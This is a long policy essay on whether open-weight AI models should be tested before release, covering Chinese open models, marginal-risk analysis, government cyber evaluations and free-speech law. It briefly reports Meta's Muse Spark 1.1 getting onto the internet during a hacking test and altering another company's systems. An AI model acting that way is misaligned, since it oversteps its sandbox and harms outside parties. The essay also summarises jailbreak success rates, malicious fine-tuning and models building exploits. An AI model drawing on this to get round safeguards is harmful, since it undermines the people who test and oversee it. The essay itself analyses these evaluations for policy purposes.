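The open side's best recent example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's staff asked leading closed models for help analysing the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, presumably because analysing an attack looks much like planning one. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The signatories of Nvidia's letter argue more generally that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers'.

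Privacy and cost matter more in everyday use. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to a supplier. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, who asked companies why they used Chinese open models. Airbnb told them that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token (the fragment of text by which suppliers charge) as Chinese ones. That comparison left out the cost of running a model oneself.

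Open models are cheap partly because any company with servers can sell access to them, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. These companies don't have to recover the cost of training. The original developer has to recover it some other way. Nvidia can do that by selling chips, but most laboratories can't.

Libertarians also like open weights because nobody can take them back. No government could have forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 if thousands of people had already downloaded it. Some libertarians consider this the best thing about open weights, while supporters of testing regard it as the main danger. Some lawyers treat publishing the weights as protected speech.

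Meta used to be the leading American advocate of open release and published the weights of its Llama models. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta signed Nvidia's letter a year later, but by then it was selling access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Meta now appears to decide model by model, which makes it harder to cite as proof that a large company can publish everything.

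### Would testing hand the market to Chinese developers?

The most common argument in Washington is that users will switch to Chinese models if American developers have to hold back. Chinese models already accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Users had made more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, 2.6 times as many as of all Meta's models combined. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, showing that 60 per cent of its American use in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

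The congressional report warns that the OpenRouter figure may badly understate the use of open models, because it leaves out companies that run them on their own servers. But the figure could also overstate open models' share of the market, since people who use OpenRouter are shopping around, and many loyal customers of OpenAI or Anthropic buy from them directly.

These models carry some risks for American users. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that an earlier DeepSeek model was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws if the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. But the Manhattan Institute grants that there is no public evidence of a deliberate backdoor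 in a Chinese model. It also points out that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was at least as hard to hijack as any DeepSeek model, so openness itself isn't the problem.

These figures show that the Chinese lead matters, but not that testing would cause it, because the lead grew while no American law required anyone to test an open model. The Manhattan Institute blames price, Chinese state support, and American releases so irregular that developers cannot plan around them. Uren says American open models are "just not as good". A 30-day review would add little to those disadvantages, but a requirement that nobody could meet would add a lot, since it would remove American companies from the open market and leave every Chinese model in it.

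The Chinese models also limit what an American test can achieve. The UK's AI Security Institute finds that the best of them trail the most advanced closed models on hacking tasks by four to seven months. A skill that leads the US government to test a closed American model may therefore appear about half a year later in an untested Chinese open one. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would keep these models off government devices but would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

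### Why permanence is a reason to test

Supporters of testing think open models need it more than closed ones because nobody can recall open weights. The developer of a closed model can still correct a danger that it missed before release.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw that lets criminals do $100 million of damage a month, and a test catches half of such flaws. A closed developer hears from the first victims and fixes the model within two months, so the damage is $200 million. Criminals with an open model keep their copies for perhaps two years, until better defences make them useless, so the damage is $2.4 billion. On average, the test prevents $1 million of damage from the closed model and $12 million from the open one. If testing costs $10 million in delay, the figure used earlier for a test that runs alongside the developer's own checks, only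 the open model is worth testing. This assumes that criminals could not do the same damage with models they already had, which is disputed.

During a hacking test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it had put the model on sale. Tech Policy Press cites the case to argue that it makes no sense to test the closed version rigorously and then exempt the next one because its weights will be public. A critic could reply that the test caused this breach, since the outside company running it had misconfigured the equipment. But this is still behaviour one would want to know about before releasing the weights.

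If users can remove an open model's refusals, testers have to remove them too before measuring what the model can do. If a closed model and an open model know the same amount about nerve agents, the closed one might pass because it refuses to discuss them and its developer watches for people who try to get around the refusal, while the open one would fail. Testers who treated both fairly would therefore stop open models at a lower level of ability, which open models would reach first as models improved. This is roughly the "phasing out" that SB 1047's opponents feared, and it could happen even under a well-drafted law.

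Open-source advocates answer that the model is the wrong place to stop an attack. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists alternatives, such as relying on security companies that fix software flaws and on the suppliers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA. This works best where an attacker must buy from one of a few suppliers to make a weapon. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order, but a hacker can attack a hospital's old software without going through any such supplier.

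Most software flaws can eventually be fixed, which suggests delaying the release of a model's weights instead of banning it. A developer could give the model to defenders first, let them fix the flaws it finds, and publish the weights some months later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a similar approach, in which more capable models are shared under suitable conditions and held back when there is a credible threat of misuse. Delay helps much less with biological weapons, because protecting people takes longer than fixing software.

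### Exemptions in Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration initially left open models out of its testing framework, which officials showed to AI companies on 4 August 2026 but had not published. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defined a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, two terms it did not clearly define, and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the exemption covered open models made by American companies, including Nvidia's. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cited a person familiar with the talks who said that companies took part to stay in the government's good graces and that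 "China doesn't care about that".

One defence of the exemption is that open models were not yet dangerous enough to matter. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted that they did not match the best American closed models. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), defends the exemption on principle, saying that identical treatment of open and closed models "would create paperwork without producing equal protection". That is a good argument against imposing the same duties after release, but a poor one against testing before release, which works the same way for both kinds of model and protects more people when the model is open.

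The exemption also creates an odd incentive, since a company could avoid a review by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release it can never undo. Few would, because they would be giving away their most valuable product.

Officials seem to have seen the difficulty, because they told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). A week later *Wired* reported a plan to include open models once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian account of that report, adds that the White House had published neither a threshold nor a procedure. It also sensibly argues that a federal test could not replace a check by each user, because the danger depends partly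 on what the user connects the model to.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does roughly the reverse. A developer that publishes its weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free licence is exempt from the technical documentation that the Act requires of others. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Developers of those models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. They don't need a public body's permission to release a model. In August 2026, the most capable open models were exempt in Washington but were the only open models with the full set of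 duties under the EU Act.

Congress has looked for ways to help open models as well as restrict them. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The November report that Uren describes recommends a national programme that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, federal customers and shared evaluation facilities. Free testing at such facilities would remove most of the cost for a small developer, though it would not help one whose model failed. R Street Institute's *R Street suggests path for ‘navigating’ open-source AI debate* proposes a milder plan of voluntary federal guidelines and liability protection that varies with the risk.

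### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The closed laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they may cooperate on security without being prosecuted as a cartel. They want to work together against threats such as distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable in this way to build its Kimi K3 model. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming the safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

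A free-market think tank would have someone test open models before release. The test would be a condition of a legal safe harbour, so a developer that didn't want the safe harbour could still publish without a test. This meets the libertarian objection to requiring permission better than any of the bills in Congress. It also leaves a gap, because a company such as Nvidia, which has less need of a safe harbour, could still publish an untested model.

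The schedule is the difficult part. The institute says that the published models must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and it admits that the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow. If Chinese open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, at least on hacking tasks, an American model would have to trail by less to beat them. OpenAI or Anthropic would then be giving away something it had been selling only a few months before. If a model failed its evaluation, the laboratory would have to miss the schedule or publish a weaker model, and developers who had planned around the release would not get the model they expected.

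Laboratories would accept this only if they valued the safe harbour more than those sales. David Sacks, by contrast, would object because he fears a cartel. The institute answers that regular open releases would create competition just below the frontier while the companies cooperated at it.

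## How much risk does an open-weight release add?

The estimate that testing can be worthwhile for an open-weight model but not for a closed one assumed that criminals had no other way to do the damage. If an equally capable model is already free to download, releasing another adds little risk. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, tools and information. Open-source advocates want governments to judge releases by their marginal risk, which researchers have spent about three years trying to measure.

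### A test in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of the test, which has six steps for anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse. One of its two worked examples is software that searches other software for security holes. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics or worked for non-profits, but some came from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

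1. Name the threat. Attackers, from lone hackers to states, look for holes they can use to break in.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies scan their own software with similar tools and pay outsiders who report holes.
4. Look for evidence that open models add anything. In February 2024 the authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a supplier can't easily tell a criminal looking for holes from a security team doing the same.
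5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but that it was high for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill produce them on a laptop. Users could easily get round the guardrails, and there were already victims.

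Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study might still be right, but that it didn't show a marginal risk. This doesn't mean the risk is low. The main disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is missing. A libertarian would let the developer publish, while a supporter of testing would get the evidence first. Two and a half years later, evidence was still scarce, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations fail to compare open models systematically with what was already available.

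The answers at two of the steps have changed since 2024. On step 4, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence that hackers used the model, but they might have managed without it. On step 6, defenders did get better access to the best tools, because Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. But the assumption of a stable balance looks doubtful after Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing.

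The test was never meant to settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risk, and it covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### Washington's decision to watch and wait

President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains that the agency analyzed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add, apart from the risks of AI in general. The agency concluded that the government should not restrict the availability of weights.

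Opponents of testing often cite this conclusion, but the report came with conditions. NTIA (2024) called for active monitoring, and FedScoop described a plan to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if necessary. The government could collect evidence by "compelling audits" of both open and closed models, if appropriate, and could eventually restrict access. According to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA also wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match a new ability in a leading closed model.

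The NTIA's 2024 finding applied to the models of that year, as the agency acknowledged by asking for continued measurement. Trump rescinded Biden's order six months later, but government testers have done much of the monitoring anyway. Anyone who relies on the finding now has to look at the measurements made since.

### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

A developer who tests only the version it plans to publish learns little about the versions other people will make from it. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers made dangerous versions themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag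 challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have added a little biological ability but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level. An internal safety panel reviewed the work, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

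This is a good example of a pre-release test of an open model, and no law required it. It also has weaknesses that a government tester would not share. OpenAI judged its own product, and only a rich company could copy the method, since the model card credits the strength of the test to OpenAI's "field-leading training stack". Outsiders will also have years to find better ways of retraining the weights.

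OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms as well as whether it was more dangerous than existing open models. The comparison alone would be a poor guide. If every developer compares its model only with the best open model already out, each release can seem harmless while the total risk grows to a level nobody would have approved in a single step. On an index of general ability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, gpt-oss scored 141 and the closed model o3 scored 147. By April 2026 an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. The index doesn't measure weapons knowledge, but these scores suggest how quickly a comparison with last year's closed model goes out of date.

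Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Users can undo a model's refusals, but if the model never learned the material, they would have to supply it themselves. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026 and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they give no figures for the effect. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing such material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk.

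Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A model can program well without training on much text about pathogens, but finding a security hole takes largely the same skills as fixing one. A model too weak to help attackers may therefore also be too weak to help defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who turned to an open model during the July attack.

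### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the worry is mostly about novices, because experts need less help. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments. But a novice with a perfect protocol can still contaminate the sample or misjudge whether cells are healthy.

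*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public attempt to test directly whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work in a real laboratory with or without help from language models, on skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they could not pick a flattering measure afterwards, and independent judges assessed the results. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups on the main outcome.

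This study is the best evidence available to people who doubt the warnings about biological risk. It is stronger evidence than the other side's benchmark scores because it measured what people did. Its result agrees with two earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite, which found that language models gave people little advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

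A trial of this size can still miss a large effect. Suppose the researchers had split the 153 people evenly and that access to a model doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent. With about 76 people in each group, the trial would fail to detect this difference about six times in ten. Harder tasks make a difference even harder to detect because fewer people succeed. The participants were also ordinary novices using models from mid-2025, while a determined group might spend a year on the problem and recruit someone with training. The trial is a reason to doubt that the models of 2025 made amateurs dangerous, but it can't settle the question for later models, open or closed.

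### How far behind are open models?

If the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, the marginal risk of an open release depends on how far it lags behind them. Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as the new open one and counting the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier figure, from October 2025, of about three months. The lag was longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in August 2026, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

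The figure of four to seven months in hacking comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2, the previous version, and a DeepSeek model. The institute gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

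CAISI tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). It reached the same conclusion about hacking but found a bigger lag in general ability. CAISI's parent agency later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Who measured | Model and ability | Lag |
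|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models, general | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
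| CAISI's parent agency, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI finds open models further behind in hacking than in general, and CAISI finds the reverse. They use different sets of tests, so I wouldn't read much into a two-month difference.

These figures may be too low, because public tests tend to overstate models' abilities. On a public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos 99.5, but on a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos 80. Z.ai had claimed that its model was about as good at coding as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 or 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, estimates that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor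 of two. But the figures may instead be too high, because UK AISI did not make the special effort a serious attacker would to get the best out of the open models.

The release date is also an imperfect starting point, because a laboratory can use a model privately for months before selling it, or never sell it. The lag varies widely by task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November 2026 trial by the security firm A Security, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in newly built web applications, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost 81 cents per flaw, against at least $9.54 for the closed models. The firm warned that its costs left out parts of a full scan, and the comparison did not include Anthropic's models.

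### What the government testers found

The tests of Chinese models also show what an open model can do in practice, whatever its rank. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together while Moonshot was selling access to it but had not yet published the weights. They released their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, but had no power to delay publication (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

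On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks from them. Kimi K3 never built the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

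These averages are reassuring, but Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. An attacker who can run a model on their own machines can keep trying, so a one in ten chance may be enough. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and was deliberately built with a way in, and the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a foothold. The systems of many small businesses and clinics would fit that description.

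GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks without describing them as crimes. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it did not test a version with the refusals removed.

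The private security firm Irregular has since tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. If that result is typical, the open model was nearly level with one that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell widely four months earlier. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in people finding open models alarming, and Irregular's figures suggest a wider gap. Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may also be recall. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested the model on finding flaws in open-source code, it drew on code it remembered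 from training in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs the firm examined.

### What a few months are worth

Critics and supporters of testing mostly agree that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four to seven months, but they draw opposite conclusions. Critics conclude that stopping one release achieves little, because someone else will soon release an equivalent. UK AISI describes the same months as a short window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the same view in his newsletter, Import AI (2026).

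The earlier example can illustrate the critics' argument. In it, criminals could do $100 million of damage a month for two years with a flawed open model, and a $10 million test prevented $12 million of damage on average. But if a rival will release an equally dangerous model five months later, blocking the flawed one prevents only five months of damage instead of 24. The test is then worth $2.5 million, a quarter of its cost, and would pay for itself only if the damage were at least $400 million a month.

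The result changes if defenders use the time to prepare. If five months of preparation cut the damage in the remaining 19 months by a quarter, the test would be worth almost $5 million, and it would cover its cost once the damage reached about $205 million a month. Testing open models therefore makes sense for the most dangerous abilities but not for minor ones, which is roughly what marginal risk was meant to show. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly recommends the most intensive testing for an open release that is more capable than the best closed models, because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

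The supporters' case is weakest on how much defenders can do in five months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He therefore argues against publishing dangerous abilities at all. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more.

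Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because anyone can study it to learn where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders who find flaws during the window also have to get the fixes onto people's computers quickly, and a longer window would not solve that.

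The critics' case has a weakness too, because it assumes that a rival will publish an equivalent model. Any developer can say that someone else will do so within months, but this is true only as long as enough developers keep publishing. The leading open models come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, and in 2026 some of these became more cautious. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests, and Alibaba launched its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The draft could also limit overseas use of "world-leading" language models. If Beijing adopts and enforces the ban, a dangerous open release by an American company would have fewer substitutes, and its marginal risk would rise.

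## Is a ban on releasing untested models an unconstitutional restraint on speech?

Some lawyers think that publishing an AI model is speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". On that view, a ban on releasing untested models is like a ban on selling books that no official has read. An American agency might therefore have no power to stop a release, even if a test showed that publishing the model's weights would give criminals a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere.

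No court has ruled on such a ban, so lawyers on both sides argue from earlier cases about encryption software, films and an article on hydrogen bombs.

### Licences to publish

English printers once needed an official's permission to print a book. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, and later lawyers took freedom of the press to mean, above all, freedom from such licences. Licensing is the classic prior restraint, a ban in advance that American courts presume unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing prior restraints as the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of press freedom.

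Courts give governments more room to punish people for publishing than to stop them from publishing. By the time of a punishment, the public has seen the material, and the government has to persuade a court that publishing it was illegal. A censor can block material without the public learning what was blocked, so Bastiat's point about unseen losses applies here too. Libertarians want a presumption in favour of releasing new technology, and the Constitution already contains one for speech.

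That presumption is very hard to overcome. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers still use his phrase as the test. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Then a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

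Few dangerous models would meet Stewart's test. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster justifies an expensive precaution, but nobody could say that releasing the model would "surely" cause the disaster. A ban's constitutionality therefore depends heavily on whether a court would treat releasing a model as publishing something.

### What courts have decided about code

The popular version of the argument is that code is speech and AI models are code, so AI models are speech and the government may not control them. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) makes this argument in response to the export controls on Anthropic's models. The premise that code is speech comes from *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

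In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to post it online. The government classed strong encryption as a munition. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, Bernstein would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a federal district judge ruled that the program was speech and the licence requirement was a prior restraint. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. The panel reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code, the version of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians do in equations.

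The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before more of its judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the decision that people cite for "code is speech" has had no legal force since. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the larger group of judges never ruled.

The *Bernstein* ruling was also narrower than the slogan. The panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein (2024) says in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that *Bernstein* shows only that something can be code and still be speech. CounterPunch's argument depends on the much stronger claim that all code is speech.

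Other courts have since dealt with software. Rozenshtein describes these cases, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) covers them at greater length.

| Case | What the government restricted | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Exporting encryption source code | Held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that its function matters too |
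| *CFTC v. Vartuli* (Second Circuit, 2000) | Selling software that gave trading advice without registering | Upheld the requirement and did not treat the software as speech |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Distributing a program that unlocked DVDs | Treated the code as speech but upheld the ban |
| *United States v. Alavi* (Arizona district court, 2008) | Exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor | Let the prosecution go ahead |
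| *Defense Distributed v. State Department* (Texas district court, 2015) | Posting designs for 3D-printed guns | Declined to suspend the restriction |

These courts have been more willing to call code speech than to stop governments from restricting it. *Corley* is the closest parallel to a ban on publishing weights, because the judges accepted that the program was expressive and still upheld the ban on posting it.

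They could do so because the ban was content-neutral, meaning it targeted what the program did and not what it said. A content-neutral rule must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important public purpose and a reasonable fit between the rule and that purpose. A rule that singles out a topic or an opinion is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must then show a compelling purpose and restrict little more speech than that purpose requires. Much of the argument about AI concerns which standard applies.

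### Are weights speech?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect weights. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody writes weights, and even a skilled engineer can learn almost nothing from a file of several billion numbers without running it or analysing it with other software. Weights work as instructions for how a machine responds to an input, so they resemble object code more than they resemble Bernstein's program.

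One could reply that weights at least convey information about themselves. Rozenshtein answers with an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who argues that letting someone take apart a new padlock is the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield during the debate over SB 1047, applies this reasoning to safety laws. The three disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the free-speech objection to it was weak. They compare a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats distributing weights as conduct.

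Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, disputes the premise that weights are instructions. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he argues that weights are data and that the instructions are in the algorithms that do the calculating. In a language model, the data come from a huge body of writing that people chose and weighted. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, and Paradis sees no reason why that should change when the result is a model. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

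Paradis also doubts that it matters whether anyone can read the weights, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD and the First Amendment still protects music. The comparison is weak, as he partly concedes, because a CD plays the song that the musicians recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody composed. He answers that the Supreme Court has never limited strict scrutiny to speech that conveys a distinct idea. In *Moody*, however, Justice Alito suggested that the Court should.

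Paradis thinks that model weights deserve the strongest First Amendment protection and algorithms deserve less. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not weights. Since specialists disagree so sharply, a legislator would be unwise to count on either answer.

Paradis's argument is most persuasive about choices that affect a model's outlook. Frazier (2026) makes a related point in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, that the government could not easily regulate the contents of the documents in which developers set out a model's values. A rule about whether a model can break into a power company's network has little to do with outlook. But if testers told an open-weight developer to remove certain virology papers from its training data, they would be ordering it to change which writing it includes in a collection,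 and the order would be unusually exposed to Paradis's objection.

### What the model writes

Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not justify banning a video game on the grounds that nobody reads its machine code, because the ban would stop people from playing it. People may have a similar right to use a model. He adds that most users reach models through a company's website and don't need the weights. This answers open-weight developers well, but it doesn't help a government that wants to block the release of a closed model, since that would stop people from using the model at all. The government would have to argue that older and rival models were fair substitutes.

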